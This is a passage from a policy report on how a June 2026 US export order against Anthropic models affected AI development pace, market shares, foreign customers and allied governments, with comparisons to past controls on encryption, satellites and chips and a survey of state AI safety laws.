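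This is a serious objection to the figure for apps that disappeared. It is a weaker objection to the figure for new apps, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. That fall began before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues had expected this because developers knew the law was coming, but the early fall could also mean that the market was filling up.

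The study's findings probably have little bearing on frontier laboratories. The apps that disappeared accounted for about 3.3% of the market, so their developers had little to lose. A company that has spent heavily on training a model won't abandon it to avoid a legal bill. The findings are a better guide to the small companies that build products on top of frontier models, because many of them, like app developers, try ideas without knowing which will succeed.

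### Pace: how much of a lead a review takes

Controls can slow AI development at different stages. A pause in training slows research inside the laboratory. A review before release delays the product but leaves the developer free to use the new model internally, including to help build the next one. The June order mainly cut off customers, although it also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

Delays matter at the frontier because leads are short. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but none of the 17 models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 kept it for 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. In 2026 the administration considered both 30-day and 90-day reviews. A 30-day review could take up about 60% of a typical lead, and a 90-day review could last longer than the lead itself.

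These percentages assume that the review begins on the day the developer would otherwise have released the model. But developers already test their models before release, and officials can run their own tests at the same time. The table compares a review that starts after the developer's testing ends with one that overlaps it by 21 days, an invented figure. The last column shows how far the frontier moves during the added delay, at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

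| Length of review | Overlap with the developer's tests | Added delay | Share of a 49-day lead | Progress on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | 30 days | 61% | 1.2 points |
| 30 days | 21 days | 9 days | 18% | 0.3 points |
| 90 days | None | 90 days | 184% | 3.5 points |
| 90 days | 21 days | 69 days | 141% | 2.6 points |

Running a government review alongside the developer's own pre-release work avoids much of the delay only if the review is short. To shorten the delay from a 90-day review, a government would have to start well before the model is finished, when test results are a poorer guide to the final version.

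A company loses part of its lead only if its rivals don't face the same delay. If every leading developer has to wait 30 days, each model and the one that overtakes it arrive equally late, so leads last as long as before. The public gets each new model a month late, a loss of about 1.2 points on the index. That loss doesn't grow with each release, but it would if the wait also slowed research, for example by postponing revenue the developer needs to pay for computing power.

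The median also somewhat understates how long leads last in practice. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear changes. Customers also don't all switch on the day a rival scores slightly higher, so a commercial lead can outlast a lead on the index. A 30-day review would take up 36% of the 84 days for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index in 2024.

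### Pace: the AI record after June 2026

Large changes in the pace of AI progress show up in the index. Epoch AI estimates that the top score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models such as o1-mini arrived. A slowdown of similar size after June 2026 would eventually show up too.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the models that set new records from September 2024 until 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 took first place with a score of 162.5. No later model on Epoch's list, which runs to 13 August, beat Fable 5. The closest was another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6 on 24 July. On the trend, a new leader released around that date would have scored about 163.7. Opus 5's score was within the range, 160.5 to 168.9, where Epoch's method places nine in ten new leaders, so the shortfall may not indicate a slowdown.

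The slow period may also have begun before the order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, less than a point below Fable 5, and in an earlier edition of the index it was slightly ahead. The top score therefore barely changed between late April and mid-August, and Lutnick's letter arrived seven weeks into that period. The list ends before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, so it can't show how the period ended.

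An interruption of 18 days is too short to show up in the index, because the frontier usually moves only about 0.7 points in that time. The bottom of Epoch's range for mid-August is 3.2 points below the trend, or almost three months of progress. Even if the order had set back the whole frontier by two months, the next leading model could still have scored within that range.

Release dates offer another way to look for a break. Epoch AI lists no new American model between the releases of Fable 5 on 9 June and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June. Three weeks is fairly long, but the list also has a 50-day gap between December 2025 and February 2026, months before the order. From 30 June to 13 August, American companies released at least 14 models on the list, compared with five in the 45 days before Lutnick's letter. The count slightly overstates the industry's output, since three of the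 14 are versions of GPT-5.6. Those three were also late, because OpenAI had limited their first release at the government's request.

OpenAI didn't lose any time at the top of the index because of that 13-day preview. Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, scored 161.1, so it would have ranked below Fable 5 even if OpenAI had released it to everyone on the first day. Fable 5 also kept its lead, although it was offline for more than a third of the time a typical lead lasts. Anthropic still lost the customer use Fable 5 would have had in those weeks.

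Growth after the order doesn't prove that the order did no harm. The harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the order, which nobody can observe. Suppose a company's monthly sales would have grown from $4 billion to $6 billion over a summer, but an order held them to $5.5 billion. Sales still rose by more than a third, but by the end of the summer the company was missing out on $500 million in sales a month. Something similar may have happened with apps. Janßen and colleagues report that revenue from Android apps rose from about $43 billion in 2016 to $96 billion in 2019, while the number of new apps fell by about half.

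A weak summer wouldn't prove that the order did harm, either, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after the July attack on Hugging Face, for reasons unrelated to export controls. The order probably helped OpenAI and Google, since customers who lost Fable 5 could move to them. Economists' usual method, comparing Anthropic with companies the order didn't cover, would therefore overstate the loss to the industry as a whole.

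### Direction: what developers choose to build

Regulation can change what companies build even if it doesn't change how much they build. In the French data, Aghion and colleagues found that the threshold discouraged minor inventions but found no fall in more radical patents, which they identified by how often later patents cited them and how novel their text was. Their explanation is that a company near the threshold needs a large success to make crossing it worthwhile. The rules also shifted patents towards labour-saving automation, as one would expect when employing people becomes more expensive.

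A review of every new model could have a similar effect. If each review delays a release by a month, developers have a reason to save up improvements and release fewer models with larger advances. Officials would have fewer models to test, but each would differ more from the last. Experience with the old model would then be a poorer guide to the new one, and defenders would have to adjust to more at once. This is an inference from evidence on small French companies, and the evidence is mixed. Griffith and Macartney, whom Aghion and colleagues also cite, compared employment protection across countries and found the opposite, that it reduced radical innovation and did not affect minor innovation.

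Apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, as lawmakers wanted, although Janßen and colleagues found that this partly continued an earlier trend. Some of the change came from intrusive apps leaving the market. Within one quarter, 29.7% of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, had disappeared, compared with 15.6% of the others. A rule can therefore make a market safer by removing the worst products, even if the rest stay the same. Frontier AI has too few products for this to have much effect, so most of any improvement would have to come from developers changing their models.

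The June order prompted some safety work, but not obviously where it was most useful. That work was mainly Anthropic's new classifier, which was built to block one technique. The people who built it could have worked instead on the universal jailbreaks that worry the company more. The larger changes of the summer, including the pauses in training, followed the companies' own incidents.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that developers might keep their models just under a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but this is unlikely to be deliberate avoidance. The estimate isn't precise enough to show which side of the threshold the model is on, and American chip controls give Chinese developers another reason to use less computing power.

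Like o1-mini, the model does show how much capability such a threshold can miss. It scores about the same as GPT-5, for which Epoch's estimate, marked as speculative, is nearly seven times higher. Avoidance would be hard to detect in AI. Economists can see it among French companies because there are enough of them for a bulge to show just below 50 workers. But only a few dozen AI models a year come anywhere near the frontier, and their developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used.

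### Location: where the work happens

Whether a company gains by moving depends on what makes a rule apply to it. The GDPR covers users in Europe wherever the developer is based, so a developer that moves from Munich to Singapore must still comply unless it gives up its European users. The June order applied to an American company's dealings with foreigners, so it gave American developers some reason to work elsewhere. Leaving would be difficult, though, because a developer would have to take its model weights with it, and the government could require a licence for that.

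App developers don't seem to have withdrawn only from Europe. Janßen and colleagues found that the apps that disappeared for German users had also disappeared outside the EU. The apps may have earned too little to be worth maintaining in two versions, or Google may have removed them. A frontier developer is more likely to withhold a model from just one region, because it has valuable customers elsewhere and can block users by country.

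The frontier hasn't left the United States. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Those figures predate the June order. In the later list, which runs to mid-August, the best Chinese model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on 16 July. The first American model to score at least that much was GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, a little over four months earlier.

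The gap was therefore close to the shortest on record soon after the order, but the order probably did not cause this. Kimi K3 came out less than five weeks after Lutnick's letter, so Moonshot had almost certainly begun training it before then. If the order did help Chinese developers, perhaps by sending them foreign customers who had lost access to Claude, the effect would appear in models they trained later.

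A developer's nationality is also a crude measure of where the work happens. Epoch's tables list Google DeepMind as American in one analysis and British in another. A company can keep its headquarters in California while it hires researchers in London and rents computing power in Malaysia, and none of this would show in its models' scores. Detecting a move would take figures on where developers hire and build data centres, and where founders start companies. The growth of South-East Asian imports suggests that chip controls have already changed where data centres are built. Researchers would probably move more slowly because they have families and visas to consider, although the June order gave foreign staff in the United States a new reason to consider moving.

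### Concentration: who can afford the rules

Many of the costs of following a rule are fixed. If a safety assessment costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million pays 50%. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Of these, 85% named administrative burdens as a difficulty in complying with the GDPR, and 48% named additional costs. More than a third said they didn't know the regulation's details well enough. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided against launching one. Developers who had already gone out of business couldn't answer, so the survey probably understates the burden.

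The immediate effect on market shares was probably small because the apps that disappeared had few users. The new apps that were never launched matter more for competition, since some might have grown into rivals to the leading apps, and first-year market shares would not show this potential loss.

Governments often protect small companies by exempting them, as the French threshold does, but that exemption moved part of the problem to companies about to outgrow it. A threshold of training computation could do the same to AI start-ups approaching the frontier. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as training computation increases. Each step would then be too small to be worth avoiding, though more companies would face some burden.

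A few companies already dominated frontier AI before governments began to restrict releases. OpenAI built ten of the 13 models that set the records in Epoch AI's trend, Google built two and Anthropic built one. Other developers moved closer to the top in the weeks after the June order. On 12 June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models within seven points of the top score, or about half a year of progress. By mid-August, Moonshot, Google, Alibaba and xAI also had models within that range.

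These figures are weak evidence against critics of regulation, who would have predicted the opposite. The top score didn't rise in those two months, which gave everyone else time to catch up. The result also depends on the size of the band, since there were still only two developers within four points of the top in August. Two of the four newcomers are Chinese, so American release controls didn't apply to them. The index measures ability, but a company's market power also depends on its customers, its revenue and the computing power it can buy.

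Intervention can increase or reduce concentration in the AI industry. An order against a single leading model delays its developer and gives rivals a chance to catch up, whereas a costly review for every developer favours those that can afford it. Early access can also favour large companies among AI customers. The companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had a head start of only 13 days, but if the government helps choose the first customers for every new model, the same large companies could get a head start several times a year.

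## What controls do to access across borders

The June order excluded foreign users on purpose, whereas Americans lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. People abroad could still use other American models, such as GPT-5.5, but they had learned that Commerce might cut those off too. An organisation outside the United States that wants to avoid this risk can run an open-weight model, which in 2026 usually means a Chinese one, or help pay for a model built in its own country.

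### What each option costs a user abroad

Closed American models are the strongest available, but customers can use them only through the developer's servers. Foreign customers may also have to reveal more about themselves. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the affair to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. In companies with staff in several countries, the law may forbid American employees to share a restricted model with foreign colleagues.

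Nobody outside a company can switch off an open-weight model that runs on the company's own servers. According to Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, the French telecoms company Orange compares running a Chinese model this way to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, since the model sends no data abroad. Running the model locally addresses the fear of spying, but not the fear that its developer trained hidden faults into it. The best open-weight models also trail the closed ones by some months. According to the National Law Review, a business subject to American export rules can risk breaking them by how it uses a Chinese model.

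Many customers, however, rent open-weight models from a cloud company instead of running them themselves. In August, Moonshot AI was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report cited in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). If a German company used Kimi K3 through Microsoft, Washington could still order Microsoft to withdraw it, even though the model is Chinese.

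Building a frontier model domestically is slow and expensive. According to the National Law Review, the United States and China account for roughly 90% of the computing power used for frontier development. The Review also cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. Among companies elsewhere, France's Mistral comes closest to the frontier, but its main model, though a strong open-weight one, is not a frontier model.

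Many national projects therefore start from somebody else's open-weight model. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. The National Law Review argues that such projects inherit the legal risks of the model they build on. They still gain some independence, because nobody can take back weights that a government has already downloaded. They depend on the original developer mainly for the next version.

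### Macron's warning and the response of allied governments

On 17 June, five days after Lutnick's letter, G7 leaders had a working lunch in France with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The National Law Review, President Emmanuel Macron told them that Washington's power to "turn off the switch" overnight threatened both American AI companies and the economies that build on their models.

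In KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026), an Associated Press report, Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist". He did not object to controls as such, and agreed that democracies should keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments. He proposed that democracies' security agencies start by cooperating with one another. An exemption for close allies would have met much of his criticism. Macron also had a national industry to promote, and he promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation failed.

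Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so any pilots had barely begun. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Another candidate, Édouard Philippe, proposed a law to favour European technology in public purchasing, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico article.

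Allied governments had begun to seek independence before the order. The European Commission had proposed a package on chips, AI and cloud computing earlier in June, and the week before the order Canada had published a national AI strategy that promised more choice of AI tools. President Trump's conduct over Greenland and trade had already made Europeans uneasy about American technology. The order then gave advocates of these plans a vivid example.

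European researchers disagreed about what to do next. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who wants an "Airbus moment" of joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing. Several European governments paid for years to create Airbus as a rival to American aircraft makers. Europe would have to keep paying for frontier models, though, because they can fall behind within months, while an airliner can stay in production for decades. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and that Europe also lacks large data centres and enough electricity.

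Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't think Europe can build models to compete with Fable 5. He would have Europe secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments and through credible threats in trade policy. This would cost much less than building models, but a contract with Anthropic alone would be little use, because Anthropic can't promise to serve a customer if the Commerce Department forbids it. The American government would have to make the promise, and Europe would need something to withhold if that government broke it.

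At the G7 lunch, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, suggested the more modest aim of having democracies produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. A second-best model from an allied country would have reduced the harm in June, provided that the ally didn't impose its own controls at the same time.

### Where the 61% figure comes from

Commentators often cite data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, as evidence that customers have moved to Chinese models. OpenRouter counts tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that developers use to measure and price the use of a model. The National Law Review reported in July that Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of OpenRouter's tokens.

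The same percentage appeared more than three months before the June order. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) took it from data OpenRouter published on 24 February. Chinese models had processed 5.3 trillion tokens in a week, or 61% of the 8.7 trillion processed by the ten most popular models. But OpenRouter's total for all models was about 12.1 trillion, so the Chinese share of all tokens was about 44%, or somewhat more if the 5.3 trillion left out Chinese models below the top ten.

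Free offers also inflated the February figure. The most popular model, MiniMax M2.5, processed 2.45 trillion tokens that week, almost triple the previous week's total, after two coding tools let users try it for free.

The National Law Review may have had newer data, since later counts came out at similar levels. Those counts differ on when Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) puts it in February. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, from the financial news site Wallstreetcn, covers only the tokens that American companies use and puts it in March. *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported in mid-September that Chinese models had led for 20 weeks in a row, so their lead began around the end of April. All three dates fall before 12 June.

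The rise had started even earlier. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, studied over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. It found that Chinese open-weight models had grown from almost nothing in late 2024 to nearly 30% of all tokens in some weeks of 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports another count, from CNBC, that covers the months before and after the June order.

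| Period | What the figure covers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest week of late 2024 | All tokens | 1.2% (Aubakirova and colleagues) |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | All tokens, weekly average | 13% (Aubakirova and colleagues) |
| One week in February 2026 | The ten most popular models | 61% (Gülen) |
| The same week | All tokens | At least 44% (calculated from Gülen) |
| From 8 February 2026 | OpenRouter traffic, by week | Above 30%, at most 46% (The Decoder) |
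| July 2026 | Tokens used by American companies | About 58% (Wallstreetcn) |
| 7 to 13 September 2026 | All tokens | 48% (calculated from Yicai Global) |

The two 2026 figures for all tokens are the most comparable. They suggest that the Chinese share was only slightly higher in September than in February, although OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew about tenfold in between. The share varied much more than that from week to week, and the free offers inflated the February figure, so the underlying rise may have been greater.

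### Whether the order moved customers

*The Undercut*, from the newsletter AI Central, claims that American companies' use of Chinese models surged while Fable 5 was offline. It places the peak week, at 46%, in June, but doesn't show whether that week came before or after Lutnick's letter. It also dates the start of the shift to February.

Any sudden move away from Fable 5 would have been small, because few customers could have built a product on it in three days, and those who had could switch to an older Claude model or GPT-5.5. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that OpenRouter processed 47.1 trillion tokens in the week ending 15 June, 5.6% more than the week before. Its traffic grew by about 9% a week on average from late February to mid-June, so nothing unusual is visible in the total, though the shutdown affected only the last few days of that week.

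The share among American companies reached 63% in the first week of July, when Fable 5 was already back. OpenAI was still limiting GPT-5.6 to its preview customers, which might have helped Chinese developers a little, but other causes became stronger over the month. Tencent and Nvidia began offering models for free, and OpenRouter's traffic rose by about 150% in one week. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a July article in Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that people downloaded Kimi more than 930,000 times in the following week, three times as many as the week before.

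Price explains much of the longer trend. Cheng reports that a million output tokens cost $25 with Claude Opus 4.8, about 89 times the $0.28 they cost with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The start-up Lindy moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek and says it saves millions of dollars. Aubakirova and colleagues found a surprisingly weak link between price and use across models in 2025, with a 10% lower price associated with 0.5 to 0.7% more use. But cheap models were often worse, and the researchers expected price to matter more as the quality gap shrank.

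OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. Cheng says its customers are more often cost-conscious independent developers and start-ups than large companies. Shares of tokens also differ greatly from shares of spending. An August article in Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, which would mean its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese models spread.

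However, Ramp, a business payments firm, found that 43.5% of the American businesses in its data paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Anthropic gained more than any other developer in the month after its shutdown. The share of AI-buying businesses paying for services that give access to open-weight and Chinese models also rose, from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic. Ramp's economist concluded that most firms won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough, which would limit the commercial damage from losing only the newest model.

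Most of these figures describe American customers, whom the order did not bar. Macron's warning was about customers abroad, and the evidence on them is mainly what executives say. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June, Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision told Reuters that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Siemens named DeepSeek and Qwen among those it uses. An Orange representative said the restrictions had made it "patently clear" that Europe needs a service nobody can switch off "on a whim". These companies were using a mix of models before the order, so their answers show that they saw the danger but not that they moved any spending in response. A better test would be to compare foreign customers' bills for all American models before and after June, including the models that Commerce did not restrict.

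The lasting effect may also appear slowly. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early customers of a model stay with it for months because they have built their work around it. A bank in Frankfurt that was nervous about Claude in June would probably not replace a working system, but it might choose something else for its next project. Baker McKenzie's Brian Hengesbaugh, quoted by Bracy, advises companies to include the loss of an AI model in their business continuity plans. A company that does so will buy at least some services from a second supplier, though that supplier could well be American.

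### Earlier controls on encryption, satellites and chips

The United States has tried several times since the Cold War to keep other digital and dual-use technologies from foreign rivals. The cases differ considerably in what the government tried to withhold.

| Technology | Dates | What the control did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1990s | Treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it | The software spread anyway, and in 1996 most commercial encryption moved to lighter Commerce rules |
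| Intrusion software | 2013 international agreement, US draft rule in 2015 | Required licences for tools used to build or run software that breaks into computers | Security researchers objected and Commerce withdrew the draft |
| Commercial communications satellites | 1999 to 2014 | Put them under arms-export rules | European manufacturers gained business, though how much is in dispute |
| Advanced chips | Since October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China | Slower Chinese access, with some use of chips in third countries |
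| AI Diffusion Rule | January to May 2025 | Controlled chips and closed model weights worldwide, with easier terms for close allies | The new administration dropped it just before companies had to comply |

Critics of AI controls most often cite encryption. Federal investigators spent years investigating Phil Zimmermann after PGP, his free email encryption program, spread abroad, but never charged him. Cody says the government gave way because it could not contain mathematics that anyone could publish. American companies had also been selling weaker encryption abroad than at home, which left a market for foreign developers with stronger products. This is a close precedent for open-weight models but a much weaker one for Fable 5, because anyone with a copy of PGP could pass on the whole program, while Fable 5's users could pass on only its answers.

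The controls on intrusion software were aimed at surveillance companies that sold to repressive governments, but failed because their wording also covered defenders. Commerce had published a draft rule for comment, so it heard the security industry's objections and withdrew the rule before it did any harm. Lutnick's June letter had no comment period, so the security leaders could object only after the models were offline.

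The history of satellite controls comes closest to supporting Macron's claim that controls hurt American sellers. In 1998, Congress ordered that commercial communications satellites be moved under arms-export rules, after fears that American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets. A European manufacturer then advertised satellites without parts that needed an American licence, and some were launched on Chinese rockets. Congress allowed satellites to return to the Commerce Department's rules in 2013, and most did in 2014.

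American industry groups blamed the controls for a large fall in their share of the world market. The size of the fall depends on the starting year and on whether the count includes satellites built for governments, which rarely buy abroad. European manufacturers were also improving, and orders dropped everywhere after the telecoms boom ended around 2001. The controls very probably cost American companies some sales, but it isn't fair to blame them for the whole decline. OpenRouter's figures are easy to misread in the same way.

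Controls on advanced chips are the defenders' best precedent. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* recalls that the Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard and a high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and free trade in the rest. Even Cody concedes that the limits on chipmaking machines have slowed China. But the controls on chips have changed often. In April 2025 Commerce required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed for China under the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. Sales resumed in July. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider exports of the stronger H200-class chips case by case. These reversals make it difficult to tell how much a steady policy would have achieved.

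The AI Diffusion Rule might have shown how foreign customers respond to a worldwide control on AI, but it ended too early. It required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allied countries. The June order was broader in this respect, because Lutnick's letter exempted no allies. A year before that order, foreign companies had seen one administration impose a worldwide control and the next drop it by press release. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement ending enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

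### Why chips, weights and remote access differ

Chips are hard to copy, so a government can control the supply by watching a few factories. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. A smuggler who gets 100 chips past customs has to take the same risk again to get more. Controls are weaker once the chips are in a data centre, because someone in another country can rent them without the chips moving again. To deal with this, a government has to find out who the data centre's customers are.

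A single leak is enough to defeat a control on model weights, because the recipient can make as many copies as they like. Cody says that someone can send a model in seconds, which is true of small models. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, still far less time than shipping a rack of servers. A control on weights can therefore work well for years and then fail completely within hours. It depends much more on the developer's security than on customs officers.

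When users reach a model remotely, the developer can decide whether to answer each request. If it serves a user by mistake, it can refuse that user later, and the user keeps the answers already received but not the model.

| | Can officials stop further use after a mistake? | Can they tell who benefits? | Where the control usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rarely, once the chips are abroad | Partly, by inspecting buyers and data centres | Smuggling and rented computing power |
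| Closed weights | No, once someone has a copy | Mostly, while the developer keeps them secure | Theft or leaks |
| Remote access | Yes, within hours | Poorly | False identities and users outside the target group |

Remote access is therefore the easiest of the three to block for everyone and the hardest to block selectively. Officials in a hurry will be tempted to shut out everyone, as happened in June. To spare its allies, a government would need a system for identifying customers in place before the emergency, and would have to accept that some skilled impostors will get through.

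### Whether the leverage is worth the lost sales

Defenders of the June order can argue, in reply to the history of encryption, that Washington can now withdraw a hosted model at any time and restore it when the danger has passed, a power it did not have over encryption. Foreign buyers may resent that power and still have no better product to buy. Keeping a dangerous capability from a hostile army for even a few months could justify some lost sales.

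The cost of cutting off foreign access depends mostly on how many customers leave for good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American developers sell $40 billion of AI services abroad each year. A complete shutdown of 18 days would cost them about $2 billion. If 5% of foreign customers never returned, developers would lose another $2 billion every year, and after three years that loss would be about three times the cost of the shutdown. A short order can therefore be expensive even if service comes back quickly. The June order covered only two new models from one company, so its direct cost abroad was presumably far smaller.

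Leverage also weakens with use. The first shutdown surprises customers, but by the second, cautious ones will have an alternative ready, and the threat will matter less to them. The customers who prepare most carefully may include the hostile governments the control is aimed at. Anthropic already barred use of its products from China, so a shutdown put little new pressure on Chinese customers who obeyed its terms. Most of the people who lost a product they were entitled to buy were in friendly countries. Leverage over those countries is of little use unless the government wants something from them, and public accounts of the June order describe demands on Anthropic, not on any foreign government.

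The allies also have leverage, because American chip controls rely on the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China and on other countries to monitor where chips go. If the June order made those governments less willing to help, it would have weakened the control that defenders regard as their greatest success. There is no public evidence that this happened, but it is a larger risk than the loss of some subscriptions. Röttger's proposal for trade threats shows that some Europeans are thinking about what they could withhold.

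The US government could keep most of its leverage and do less harm to allies by promising them in advance that a shutdown will exempt vetted banks, hospitals and public bodies. The Commerce Department's list of 26 June made a similar exemption for American organisations. The National Law Review noted in July that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions, although Anthropic was working with the government to extend it to partners abroad. Cyber defenders in allied countries therefore waited longest for the model that is best at finding flaws in their software.

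### China's limits on its own models

Washington cannot cut off a foreign user who chooses Chinese models, but that user depends on what Beijing allows its companies to release. Li presents China and the United States as tightening control of frontier models together. China has had some of the laws it needs to do this for years. In 2020 it added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including the kind of algorithm that recommends videos on TikTok, so companies need the government's permission to sell them abroad. Since August 2023 it has also required many companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

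These rules have not stopped Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing weights worldwide. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to continue. Cheng describes the models as loss leaders that attract developers who may later pay the parent company for computing power and support. She also thinks state backing removes the pressure to make a profit soon. But Beijing's interest could change if a Chinese model became clearly useful for attacking Chinese networks, or if the government decided that its best models gave it a military advantage. American officials had similar worries in June.

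If Beijing forbade further releases, foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would quickly fall behind. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, a model that had not been updated for a year could handle cyber tasks only about a sixth as long as those the newest models could handle. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns Europeans not to count on commercial developers to keep publishing their weights either, and concludes that Europe needs several providers of its own.

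China also restricts what comes in. According to Cheng, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has alleged that Claude Code contains a "backdoor" that poses a "serious threat". Several US House committees have opened a joint investigation into whether the United States needs its own strategy for open-weight models, so that companies don't have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. An American open-weight model could also suit a European hospital or bank, because neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch it off. For the same reason, the US Commerce Department couldn't recall it if it proved dangerous.

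## The controls now in force or proposed, from disclosure to shutdown

Most controls on frontier AI restrict developers much less than the June order did. The lightest make a company publish its safety plans. Under heavier ones, outsiders can check those plans, a release can be delayed, or officials can switch a model off. The heaviest would stop companies from building some models at all. In December 2026, the American laws written for frontier AI were all at the light end of this range. Congress was considering powers to shut models down but had passed none, while the European Commission had been able to enforce a power to withdraw models since August.

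### Published safety plans and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies* gives its threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, the figure the Biden administration used for its own reporting duty. Developers that exceed it must publish a report before releasing or modifying a frontier model. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the report covers the model's capabilities and intended uses, and the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, says the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could injure 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Developers with at least $500 million in revenue must also publish a detailed safety framework.

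Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The law gives no official the power to delay a release, so a developer has nothing to appeal until the state seeks a penalty, which the developer can contest in court.

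New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to the California law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). It takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam in *United States*, the law firm Baker McKenzie's overview.

The main objection to these laws is that they let the company decide what is safe. A developer could publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but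 a published report is only as informative as the tests behind it, as Anthropic's September admission about its own checks showed.

The Trump administration opposed even this much regulation in Utah, where Republican legislator Doug Fiefia sponsored a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not pass. Fiefia told the panel Keith covered that he will reintroduce it in the coming session.

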